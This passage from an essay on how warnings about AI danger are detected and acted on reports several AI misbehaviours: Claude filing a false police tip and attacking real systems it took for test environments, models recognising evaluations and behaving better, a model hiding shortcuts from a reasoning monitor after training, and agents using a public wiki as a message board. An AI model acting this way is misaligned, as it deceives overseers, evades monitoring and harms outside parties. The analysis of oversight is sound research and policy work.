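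A regulator can still learn from the other 6 percent, because she needs only enough reports to notice a pattern. If each case has an independent 6 percent chance of reaching her, she has a 95 percent chance of hearing about at least one when 50 patients are harmed, and a 46 percent chance when ten are. One report will rarely convince anyone, so in practice she needs many more cases. Side effects that resemble a common illness are harder still to detect, since doctors may all make the same mistake and blame the illness.

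Voluntary reports therefore work best for harms that are frequent and easy to recognise. Beacon drew complaints of this kind because thousands of people could see the same thing happening to them. The false police tip that Claude submitted was a single event that looked ordinary to the people who received it. A system that misses 94 percent of cases can still catch a harm like Beacon, but it is unlikely to catch one like the tip.

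### Wrong about the size or the timing

A warning can correctly identify a danger and still lead to the wrong response. In 2009 the World Health Organization was right about how widely a new strain of swine flu would probably spread. But it was slow to recognise and announce that the strain was no deadlier than ordinary flu, and many countries over-reacted.

Six months before an attack, a government has many options but usually thin evidence, and by the last few hours the evidence is clearer but most of the options are gone. Under the rule, waiting makes the estimate of p more accurate but lowers e, the share of the harm that a response can prevent, so the threshold for acting rises as the evidence improves. This is one reason to judge a decision by what people could have known when they made it. Someone who acts on a 15 percent chance of disaster may be right to do so, but will usually look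 foolish afterwards because no disaster follows.

Some faults can cause both over-reaction and under-reaction, so a government can't always fix one by leaning towards the other. An institution may have learned the wrong lesson from the last crisis, or split its work among offices that each watch for one kind of threat. Its leaders may also have already made up their minds. Politicians who favoured invading Iraq in 2003 picked out the intelligence that supported their view, and leaders who don't want to act can dismiss a sound warning just as easily. More warnings don't correct any of these faults, and they may arrive faster than anyone can respond to them.

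### How well AI evaluations detect danger

Nobody knows the base rate or the hit rate for catastrophic risks from AI, because there has been no catastrophe to test the detectors on. Smaller incidents give some idea of how detection fails. Before its search of 481 million transcripts, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet during a hacking test, and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. The company found these only in August, while gathering material to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

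The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, but the investigators already knew about those four, so finding them again doesn't show that the search would catch unfamiliar cases. The search also relied on Claude to review transcripts of other Claude models, and it might overlook the same problems they do.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. A model is misaligned if it has goals or tendencies its developer did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they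 called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

Someone can doubt the detector and still agree that the risk is low. In the earlier example, a system that passes a test with a 90 percent hit rate has about a 0.1 percent chance of being dangerous, down from 1 percent. If the hit rate were 30 percent, passing would lower the chance only to about 0.7 percent. The risk would still be low, but almost entirely because it was low before the test. If the main reason for thinking the risk is low is that models have limited abilities, that reason weakens as models improve.

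Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the company's reasoning but had no independent test of its models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither.

Somebody still has to notice when a model crosses a tripwire, meaning a threshold fixed in advance that triggers an agreed response. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning that AI was speeding up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, in which case the warning should have been triggered in July but wasn't. Anthropic had also updated the threshold since its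 previous risk report, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell a missed crossing from a change in the definition.

The measurements behind such thresholds are getting worse as models' abilities grow. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. One general reason is that a test stops being informative once models can do nearly all of its tasks. Two models with perfect scores may differ greatly in what else they can do, and writing harder tasks takes time.

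### When training weakens the alarm

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) described how training can spoil this source of warnings. In one of Google's training runs, a penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts accidentally applied to its written reasoning as well.

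Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share that it took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. A monitor that relied on the model's reasoning would have reported an improvement, even though the model was not necessarily taking fewer shortcuts and the monitor was catching a smaller share of them. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

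Human organisations make this mistake too. If a company punished staff for mentioning problems in emails, they would soon stop mentioning them there. Managers would probably hear about the problems some other way, whereas a model's written reasoning is sometimes the only readable record of why it did something.

### When a model can recognise a test

A smoke detector works because its presence doesn't change how smoke behaves. An AI model, however, may be able to detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave better than it does in ordinary use. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected official emissions tests and cut pollution while they were running. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on the road.

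If a test would otherwise catch 90 percent of dangerous models, but half of those models recognise the test and behave well, its hit rate falls to 45 percent. In the earlier example, a model that passes would then have about a 0.6 percent chance of being dangerous, instead of 0.1 percent. The false-alarm rate would not change, so the test's record of warnings would not reveal the problem.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or developer. METR disagreed mainly about the assessment's sensitivity (its hit rate), because evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, might have weakened the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A good test result should reassure people less if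 the model may have recognised the test, though neither document shows that a dangerous model has gone undetected.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and take a real system for a simulated one. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, Claude attacked real systems that it had reason to think were simulated. The incidents therefore provide little evidence of how Claude would treat a system it knew to be real, but they show that a model's mistaken belief that it is in a test can be dangerous.

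Developers can avoid part of the problem by monitoring what models do in ordinary use, as the researchers did with Volkswagen's cars on the road, but the monitoring has to be good. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its risk report, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A legislator who had read only the public version would have overestimated the hit rate and been too reassured by the lack of an alarm.

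## How a warning gains attention

A legislator can believe a warning, conclude that it justifies action, and still do nothing. She may be afraid of looking foolish if nobody else seems worried, or other problems may seem more urgent. Psychologists have studied this fear, and political scientists have studied how problems compete for attention.

### The smoke-filled room

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Some students were alone, some were in groups of three, and others sat with two actors who had been told to ignore the smoke.

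| Who was in the room | How often a student reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student | 75 percent |
| Three students | 38 percent of groups |
| One student and two actors | 10 percent |

The smoke was more likely to go unreported when three students could see it than when only one could. If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report it as a student alone, at least one would have done so in 98 percent of groups (1 − 0.25³), but someone reported it in only three of the eight groups. Only one of the 24 students in these groups reported it in the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant.

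A common explanation for why people in a group fail to act on a warning is pluralistic ignorance. Each person tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, sees calm faces, and decides nothing is wrong. *Bystander Apathy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also mentions diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone hopes somebody else will go first.

Eight groups is a small sample, but later research supports the general result. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger et al., 2011) combined studies with more than 7,700 participants and found that people were less likely to help when others were present, by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker when the other bystanders were real participants, so the 10 percent figure probably exaggerates the effect when no actors are present. It was also weaker when the situation looked dangerous, which fits the theory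 that people recognise dangerous emergencies faster. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst et al.) studied security-camera footage of public conflicts in several countries and found that bystanders usually stepped in.

The smoke-filled room is probably a better comparison for AI than a fight is. Few people mistake a fight for something harmless, but smoke might be steam, and an AI model that behaves oddly in a test might just have a bug.

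### Why Yudkowsky expects no alarm for AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), used the experiment to explain what fire alarms do. An alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, and he couldn't recall ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire. Yet people will leave for an alarm when they would sit still for smoke. He explained that an alarm creates common knowledge of a possible fire, meaning that everyone knows about it and knows that everyone else knows, so nobody has to worry about looking foolish by leaving.

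Embarrassment can change a decision even when the evidence stays the same. In the earlier example, a miss was 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so the legislator should act on any warning with more than a 4.8 percent chance of being right. Suppose embarrassment makes a false alarm five times as bad for her as before. Her threshold rises to 5/25, or 20 percent, so she ignores a warning with a 15 percent chance of being right. She would act on that warning if everyone agreed that responding was reasonable.

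Yudkowsky argues that nothing will act as a fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He expects many impressive results, but thinks people will always be able to argue about what they mean. Some people once thought that beating the world chess champion would require progress towards AGI. When the computer Deep Blue did it in 1997, the main lesson was that chess was easier than they had supposed. He expects this to keep happening, because the first impressive tasks that AI masters will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated.

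Yudkowsky doesn't trust experts to see AGI coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939, by Yudkowsky's account, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. If the people closest to a breakthrough can't predict it, others are even less likely to. These cases are hand-picked, and Yudkowsky grants that people also said flight was decades away when it was. He argues that the forecast sounded the same whether flight was near or far off, so listeners could learn very little from it.

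Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that a robot would not be able to put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other said that no program would score 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. A few months later the best score on that test jumped unexpectedly, though it stayed below 80 percent. Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panel's confidence about the distant future did not rest on any model of progress.

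He also cites a survey of 352 machine learning researchers, led by Katja Grace, who later wrote the most detailed reply to his essay. Some respondents were asked about every *occupation*, and gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do them all better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. Others were asked about every *task*, and gave the same chance within 44 years. Some of the gap may come from the survey's design, because the group asked about occupations had first estimated dates for several particular jobs.

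Yudkowsky concludes that people who wait for a clear sign will wait too long. Some researchers say they will believe AGI is near when they can see how to build it, when their own work stops feeling difficult, or when a machine seems truly smart in conversation. He replies that AGI would by then be very close or already here. He suggests that people who feel too uncertain to act imagine that everyone else shared their estimate of the risk and thought it right to respond. If responding feels much easier in that case, their hesitation had little to do with the evidence.

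### Grace's reply

Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay. She tentatively accepts that people hide their fear, and she doesn't predict an alarm for AGI. But she thinks he is wrong about how people escape danger, including fires.

People often don't leave when a real fire alarm rings. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants who sat with actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. A fire at a Woolworths store in 1979 killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals or pay the bill. Grace argues that such failures undermine the common-knowledge theory, because if people sometimes ignore alarms, nobody who hears one can be sure that the others will think it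 reasonable to leave.

She guesses that alarms mostly help people who haven't noticed the fire, such as those who are asleep. Alarms can also make it easier to leave without looking frightened. A nervous person can point to the alarm instead of saying she smells smoke, and the noise is unpleasant enough to drive out people who aren't worried. In schools and dormitories, people leave because someone in charge requires it. In one of the films, people moved quickly once a person in a vest told them to go.

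Grace thinks that concern normally builds through conversation, without a moment when everyone changes their mind together. One person casually asks whether anyone can smell something. Another sniffs and says it might be smoke, someone gets up to look, and the group becomes more or less worried depending on what they find. The first person to leave stakes her reputation on there being a fire, which makes leaving easier for the next. Those who have left may then form their own group and care less about what the people inside think of them.

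Grace lists several dangers that many people took seriously without any obvious alarm. Small groups were worried enough about the ozone layer to investigate before the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence in 1976 that certain chemicals were destroying it. Several countries then restricted those chemicals. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, also started with a few people, and other scientists opposed them throughout. Even the bombing of Hiroshima, the clearest candidate for an alarm about nuclear weapons, did not make Japan surrender immediately, and the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

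These examples show that concern can spread without an alarm, but not that it spreads fast enough. Grace's list also includes COVID-19, and many governments reacted to it late. She admits that the usual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge" of AI. She also doubts that the smoke experiment proves a bias, since the students in groups were right that they were in no danger, and perhaps people on their own worry too much.

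Grace's most useful point for regulation is that people build fire alarms. Somebody decided how much smoke should set off the detector, and somebody else decided, long before any fire, that everyone must leave when it rings. Grace suggests writing cautious rules well in advance, when doing so doesn't make people look scared, and committing beforehand to act at a particular point, as with a tripwire. This brings Yudkowsky's sense of "fire alarm" closer to McCubbins and Schwartz's, because a legislature had to install theirs too.

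### How problems reach the political agenda

Unlike people in a smoky room, who have one problem to think about, legislators always have many, so they may neglect a danger even when none of them would be embarrassed to discuss it.

The political scientist John Kingdon offered an influential explanation of how problems gain political attention in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Officials learn about problems from indicators such as unemployment figures, from complaints about existing programmes, and from crises. Meanwhile, specialists develop proposals, often years before there is demand for them, and elections and the public mood change what politicians are willing to do. When a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics come together, a policy window opens. It usually closes soon, so people with a proposal ready have a large advantage.

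California's response to the Hugging Face attack fits this account. Governor Newsom could take the "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, and the attack probably helped change the politics around it.

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied focusing events such as earthquakes and oil spills. He defined these as sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or raise the possibility of worse. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. The surprise leaves people who want to keep the problem off the agenda little time to prepare. Birkland also argued that such events matter more when organised groups are ready to use them.

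The Hugging Face attack meets most of this definition because it was sudden and unusual, had an identifiable victim, and suggested that worse could follow. Claude's false police tip fits much less well. By the time the public heard about it, Anthropic had investigated and could announce a remedy along with the news. That may have been responsible, but it made the news much less surprising. An incident that only the developer can detect will rarely become a focusing event unless the damage is too great to hide.

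Some crises, such as a gradual loss of entry-level jobs or a steady rise in what AI models can do, never produce a striking event. A fire or flood can draw attention to climate change for a few weeks, but people can dispute how much it has to do with the long-term trend. Indicators matter more for these slow problems, since a graph can show a change that nobody would notice from one month to the next. But they seldom create much urgency, because next month's graph will look almost the same.

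Kingdon thought that even a striking event seldom puts a subject on the agenda by itself. The event usually has to confirm a worry that people already have, or be one of several similar events. This view is closer to Grace's gradual escalation than to Yudkowsky's single alarm.

### Would a warning shot be enough?

Many people who worry about AI hope for a "warning shot", an incident that reveals a danger before it causes a catastrophe. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an online explainer, gives the example of an AI trying to break out of a lab. A fire alarm, by contrast, would be an event that people widely accept as a sign that AGI is close. A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would have counted as one if people had agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. They had not, and when AI systems reached that standard in 2025, people drew different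 conclusions.

The Hugging Face attack came close to the explainer's example of a warning shot, but it did little damage and its victim stopped it. People can cite it as proof either that developers are losing control of their models or that ordinary security measures work. Yudkowsky compared this kind of disputable evidence to smoke.

He also doubts that institutions learn from such incidents. Under his "law of continued failure", an organisation careless enough to need a disaster is usually too careless to learn from one. For instance, a country that uses a nine-digit number as the password for everyone's bank account will not suddenly become competent when thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers. This is too strong as a general law. In Kreps's account, cryptocurrency exchanges had weak security before Mt. Gox collapsed and improved it afterwards. But the exchanges had a specific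 fault to fix and customers who might leave, whereas people may disagree about what went wrong after a warning shot from AI.

No one can count on getting a warning shot, because a model that is good at hiding its misbehaviour will produce fewer of them. If models get better at recognising tests, a fall in incidents could mean either that they have become safer or harder to catch.

### What the public thinks

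In late September 2026, the polling centre AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 American adults and found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76 percent thought it was developing too fast, as did 54 percent of Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

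Poll results can depend heavily on how a question is worded, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that asked about AI in different ways. In all five, more Americans held negative than positive views. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle answer. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

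So Americans don't seem too embarrassed to admit that AI worries them. But they answer polls individually, like the students who sat alone and usually reported the smoke. A worried person may still keep quiet at work or in a meeting. A published poll shows her that most other people are worried too, which may create a little of the common knowledge that Yudkowsky thought was missing.

Familiarity with AI has not reassured people. *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* (Wilkins, 2026) describes negative feelings growing in the United States as more people get to know the technology. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. These are only correlations, but they count against the idea that people fear AI because they have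 never used it. They also show that people can fear a technology and still use it every day.

Much of the worry predates the incidents of 2026. When Pew asked the same question in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, 38 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited. By August 2023 the figure had risen to 52 percent, the same as in the survey Roser uses. ChatGPT may be the closest thing AI has had to a fire alarm, because millions of people saw what it could do at about the same time and knew that others had seen it too.

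It is harder to tell how much incidents add. The AP-NORC poll took place two months after the Hugging Face attack, but people had other reasons to worry. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a truck driver in Minnesota said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A trend in ordinary polls can't separate these causes, but a survey experiment could, by describing the attack to a random half of the respondents before asking everyone about regulation.

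### From worry to votes

Kreps's claim that voters seldom pull the alarm on technology could still be right, because worry about AI doesn't necessarily make it a priority at elections. AP-NORC asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI, and a respondent could call all of them very important but still vote based on the cost of living.

Voters who do care about AI may not know whom to support. In the same poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither party. Only 31 percent approved of President Trump on the issue, but the Democrats had gained almost nothing from this. A party that doesn't expect to win votes on AI has little reason to spend time on it. The lack of a clear partisan divide may help in the long run, since people in both parties can worry about AI without seeming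 to side with their opponents.

Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres had become a prominent issue in major races before the November 2026 midterm elections. A data centre is easier to campaign about than loss of control over AI because it is in a specific place, people live near it, and a local politician can promise to stop it. Attention to AI can therefore grow without extending to the dangers that worry specialists most.

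### How Yudkowsky's prediction has held up

By 2026 some powerful people and institutions were raising the alarm. According to Ortutay and Sanders, even leaders of companies that develop the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, warned that such models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

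Grace suggested that a statement of concern from someone like Stephen Hawking is more like a fire alarm than any technical result is, because a respected person has taken responsibility for the judgement. The *Qiushi* essay probably has a similar effect on Chinese officials, who can now repeat the warning at less risk to themselves. It may do little to persuade Americans. Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage, and an American official who shares that fear could read the essay as an attempt to get the United States to slow down.

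| Yudkowsky's prediction in 2017 | The position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No sign short of AGI itself will persuade everyone that AGI is near. | Right so far. AI has passed many milestones, and people still disagree about what they mean. |
| Shortly before AGI, sceptics will still be saying that AI can't write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation. | AI can now do both, so sceptics have had to find other objections. |
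| Heads of major AI research groups will still be dismissing fears of catastrophe. | Wrong about several of the leading companies. |
| Any general panic will be unrelated to real progress and will focus on fairly trivial dangers. | Mostly wrong. There is worry more than panic, it grew as AI improved, and it includes loss of human control. |

The prediction that not everyone would be persuaded has held up best, but it was also the safest, since hardly any danger has ever persuaded everyone. Yudkowsky's bolder claim was that without such agreement most people would keep putting off action. On that claim, the evidence since 2023 favours Grace. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Neither that statement nor the AI employees' letter of September 2026 settled the argument, but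 each made it easier for others to speak up.

Yudkowsky did allow in his essay that the signs might become so blatant "very soon before the end" that people would feel able to say AGI was ten years away. If AGI arrives in the next few years, the recent rise in concern will fit his account quite well, and Grace's gradual escalation may have started too late.

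## What happens after a warning is heard

Even a warning that people believe and care about achieves nothing until someone acts on it. That requires the legal authority to intervene, the expertise to choose a remedy that works, and a credible sanction. Few bodies have all three. California's Office of Emergency Services can receive a report about a dangerous model, but SB 53 doesn't let it order the developer to change it. The UK's AI Security Institute has experts who test models before release, but it has no legal power to block their release.

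The 1984 argument was mainly about how Congress finds out about violations. Two later studies looked at what happens when it responds to them.

### Twenty years of hearings on one problem

US federal agencies often pay the wrong amount or the wrong person. These improper payments, such as unemployment benefits paid to fraudsters, came to $247 billion in 2022. Both parties want fewer of them, and agencies must audit a sample of past payments and report what share was improper. Congress therefore learns of the problem without an alarm, so improper payments are a good test of whether it can get a known problem fixed.

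Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, matched the rates of improper payments to congressional hearings on the subject between 2000 and 2021. Committees called officials from different agencies in different years, so Ban and Hill could check whether rates fell more at the agencies that had to testify. Their main model is:

improper payment rate = agency effect + year effect + β × hearing this year + γ × years since last hearing + error

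The agency effect accounts for lasting differences between agencies, such as the Treasury's difficulty in checking claims for one large tax credit. The year effect accounts for anything that affects all agencies at once, such as a new law or a recession. β then measures the change in the year of the hearing, and γ measures the yearly trend afterwards.

After a hearing, the rate of improper payments fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year for the agency as a whole and by about 0.17 points for individual programmes. By comparison, the White House budget office once praised a programme for cutting its rate by a full point in a year. Even a small fall can save a lot of money. The federal highway construction programme made $697 million of improper payments in 2021, and a fall of 0.2 points would have removed about $99 million of them. But the average rate across programmes rose from 4.0 percent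 in 2005 to 5.9 percent in 2021, despite scores of hearings and five new laws.

Laws and presidential orders did not clearly work better than hearings. The largest fall after these laws and orders was about 1.25 points, between 2009 and 2013, and rates began to rise again after 2016.

Rates seemed to go up in the year of the hearing itself, by about 0.6 points for agencies, though that estimate was very uncertain. Ban and Hill think the hearing probably made officials look harder for errors, so they found more. The Department of Health and Human Services told Congress that its reforms could take years to show results, and that stricter rules could temporarily raise the measured rate. The same could happen with AI. If a warning leads developers to search their logs more thoroughly, the number of known incidents will rise. A legislator who judged the response by next year's count might then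 wrongly conclude that it had failed.

Committees don't choose witnesses at random, so the agencies they called might have improved anyway. Ban and Hill found that earlier changes in an agency's rate did not predict whether a committee would call it, which eases this concern. But the result depends on the statistical method. Comparing average rates before and after a hearing showed a fall of 1.5 points, far more than a fall of 0.1 points a year would produce in the first few years. Another method, designed to avoid comparisons with agencies that had already had a hearing, showed no substantial effect, with a wide margin of error. A small improvement is plausible, but the study does not establish it.

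It also measures only the effect of holding a hearing beyond that of the constant threat of one. If that threat already leads agencies to do what Congress wants, as Weingast and Moran argued, these figures understate Congress's influence.

### When committees act, and whether agencies change

Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* (2018) covered a much wider range of problems. He collected 14,431 criticisms of federal agencies from 1991 to 2012 that could have led to a congressional hearing. More than four in five came from inspectors general, and the rest came from lists of management problems by Congress's own auditors and from editorials in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. He checked whether Congress held a hearing on each one within a year, and whether a similar criticism of the same agency appeared in the year after that.

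Committees don't simply pick the worst infractions. A committee can hold a hearing, but usually only Congress as a whole can punish an agency that ignores it. The committee therefore has to think several steps ahead:

1. It decides whether to hold a hearing.
2. If it does, the agency decides whether to comply.
3. If the agency refuses, the committee decides whether to ask Congress for a sanction or back down.

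Suppose a committee is friendlier to mining companies than the rest of Congress, and learns that the mine safety agency has been wasting money. A hearing might fix the waste, but it might also draw Congress's attention to mine safety and lead to a stricter law that the committee doesn't want, so the committee may prefer to say nothing.

The data fit this account fairly well. Hearings were 10.6 percent more likely when a committee's views were relatively close to its chamber's than when they were relatively far apart. They were also more likely when the agency's views were far from Congress's, which makes the threat of legislation more serious. It was less clear whether agreement between the committee and the agency mattered.

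To measure what hearings achieved, Feinstein paired each infraction that had led to a hearing with a similar one that had not. Both came from the same two-year Congress and concerned the same subject, and he matched them as closely as he could on nine other factors, including press attention. Infractions that led to a hearing were 18.5 percent less likely to recur. In an average year agencies committed 656 infractions, of which 239 continued or came back the next year. Feinstein estimates that 47 more would have recurred without hearings.

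A hearing in February 2002 shows how uneven the results can be. After failed Firestone tyres had caused more than a hundred deaths, Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to build a database for spotting defects and to require tyre-pressure warnings in new cars. The agency fell behind on both, and a House subcommittee criticised it for the delays at the hearing. Nine months after the hearing, the agency had finished the first phase of the database. It also published a rule on tyre pressure, but a court struck it down as too weak, and the agency was still rewriting it in September 2004. Meanwhile, the agency had fixed a third problem, inconsistent decisions about recalls, without any pressure from the hearing.

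The third problem was probably the easiest to fix, which points to a weakness in the study. If committees tend to choose problems that agencies can solve, hearings will look more effective than they are, and Feinstein can't match infractions by difficulty. He also acknowledges that he couldn't measure how much an issue mattered to donors or individual legislators. Recurrence is a rough measure too. If an agency solved one procurement problem and then developed another, the new one would count as a recurrence, and an unsolved problem would count as solved if critics stopped mentioning it.

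Feinstein is more optimistic about hearings than Ban and Hill, but both results can be right, because a hearing may get an agency to finish a late database and still do little about errors spread across millions of payments.

### What the results say about companies

Neither study shows how much a hearing would change an AI company's behavior. The effect could be larger or smaller than it was on agencies. Congress and the agencies wanted the same thing on improper payments. A company has more reason to resist, because it may lose customers or fall behind a competitor if it does what legislators want. But a large fine or an order to withdraw a product would hurt a company more than a public scolding hurts an agency.

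The studies are more useful for showing where a response can fail. The agencies Ban and Hill studied had published their error rates for years, so more information would not have solved the problem. Better reporting on AI would likewise achieve little if developers didn't know how to fix the problems they reported. A company can quickly switch off an image generator, but nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably honest.

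Feinstein's committees also show why the body that hears a warning, such as California's emergency office, needs the power to act on it. Feinstein suggests giving several committees authority over the same agency, so that one reluctant committee can't block a response. AI regulators could also have overlapping authority, though companies would then have to deal with more regulators.

### Who can order a model changed or withdrawn

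Several authorities in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom can restrict an AI model or a service built on one. Most rely on laws written for other purposes.

| Authority | Law | What it can order | Use in 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Commerce | Probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Limits on foreigners' access to a model | Cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models, June 2026 |
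| US Federal Trade Commission | Federal Trade Commission Act | An end to unfair or deceptive practices, sometimes including deletion of a model | Lifted an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, December 2025 |
| European Commission, through its AI Office | AI Act, Article 93 | Safety measures, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | No order made public |
| Italy's data protection authority | EU General Data Protection Regulation | A halt to the use of people's data | Acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, January 2025 |
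| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Online Safety Act 2023 | Changes to online platforms and, with a court's approval, blocking of them | Investigated the platform X over its chatbot Grok, January 2026 |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Data Protection Act 2018 | A halt to the use of people's data | Opened its own investigation of Grok, February 2026 |

The strongest action so far came from the American government, which has no general law for recalling an AI model. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order. Fortune reports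 that Anthropic said it had no choice but to disable the models for everyone.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Willison (2026), a software developer who was sending Fable 5 a test message every minute, lost access at 9:59 that evening. Few regulators have taken a product away from so many people so quickly.

The order followed a warning about a possible danger, and nobody had reported any harm. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, known software flaws. It said that other public models could find the same flaws without a workaround, and that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

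If Anthropic is right, this was a false alarm. But Anthropic wanted its models back on sale, and the government published neither the order nor its evidence, so outsiders could not check. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, writes that access began to return the next day. The reversal could mean that the danger was never serious or that the government and the company had dealt with it.

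Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains the directive's probable legal basis. The Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for exports that might help develop weapons of mass destruction. It regularly sends such letters to companies that sell chips to China, but it had never sent one this broad. The secrecy also encouraged speculation about motives, because the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. Anthropic says it does want the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

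The EU has come closest to creating such a process. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models (Article 91 of the AI Act), test the models itself (Article 92), and order developers to reduce risks or withdraw a model (Article 93). Before issuing such an order, it normally holds talks in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Under Article 101 it can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that it can also fine developers for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

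A fine of that size could change a company's decision. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of €20 billion and would lose €50 million by delaying a release to fix a problem. The largest possible fine is €600 million, so delaying is cheaper if the developer thinks it has more than about an 8 percent chance of being fined that much.

The Commission has used these powers cautiously. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 developers, mainly ones that weren't already talking to the AI Office informally. In early September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, and the Commission said it had received an incident report. On 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time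 for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could recall a model.

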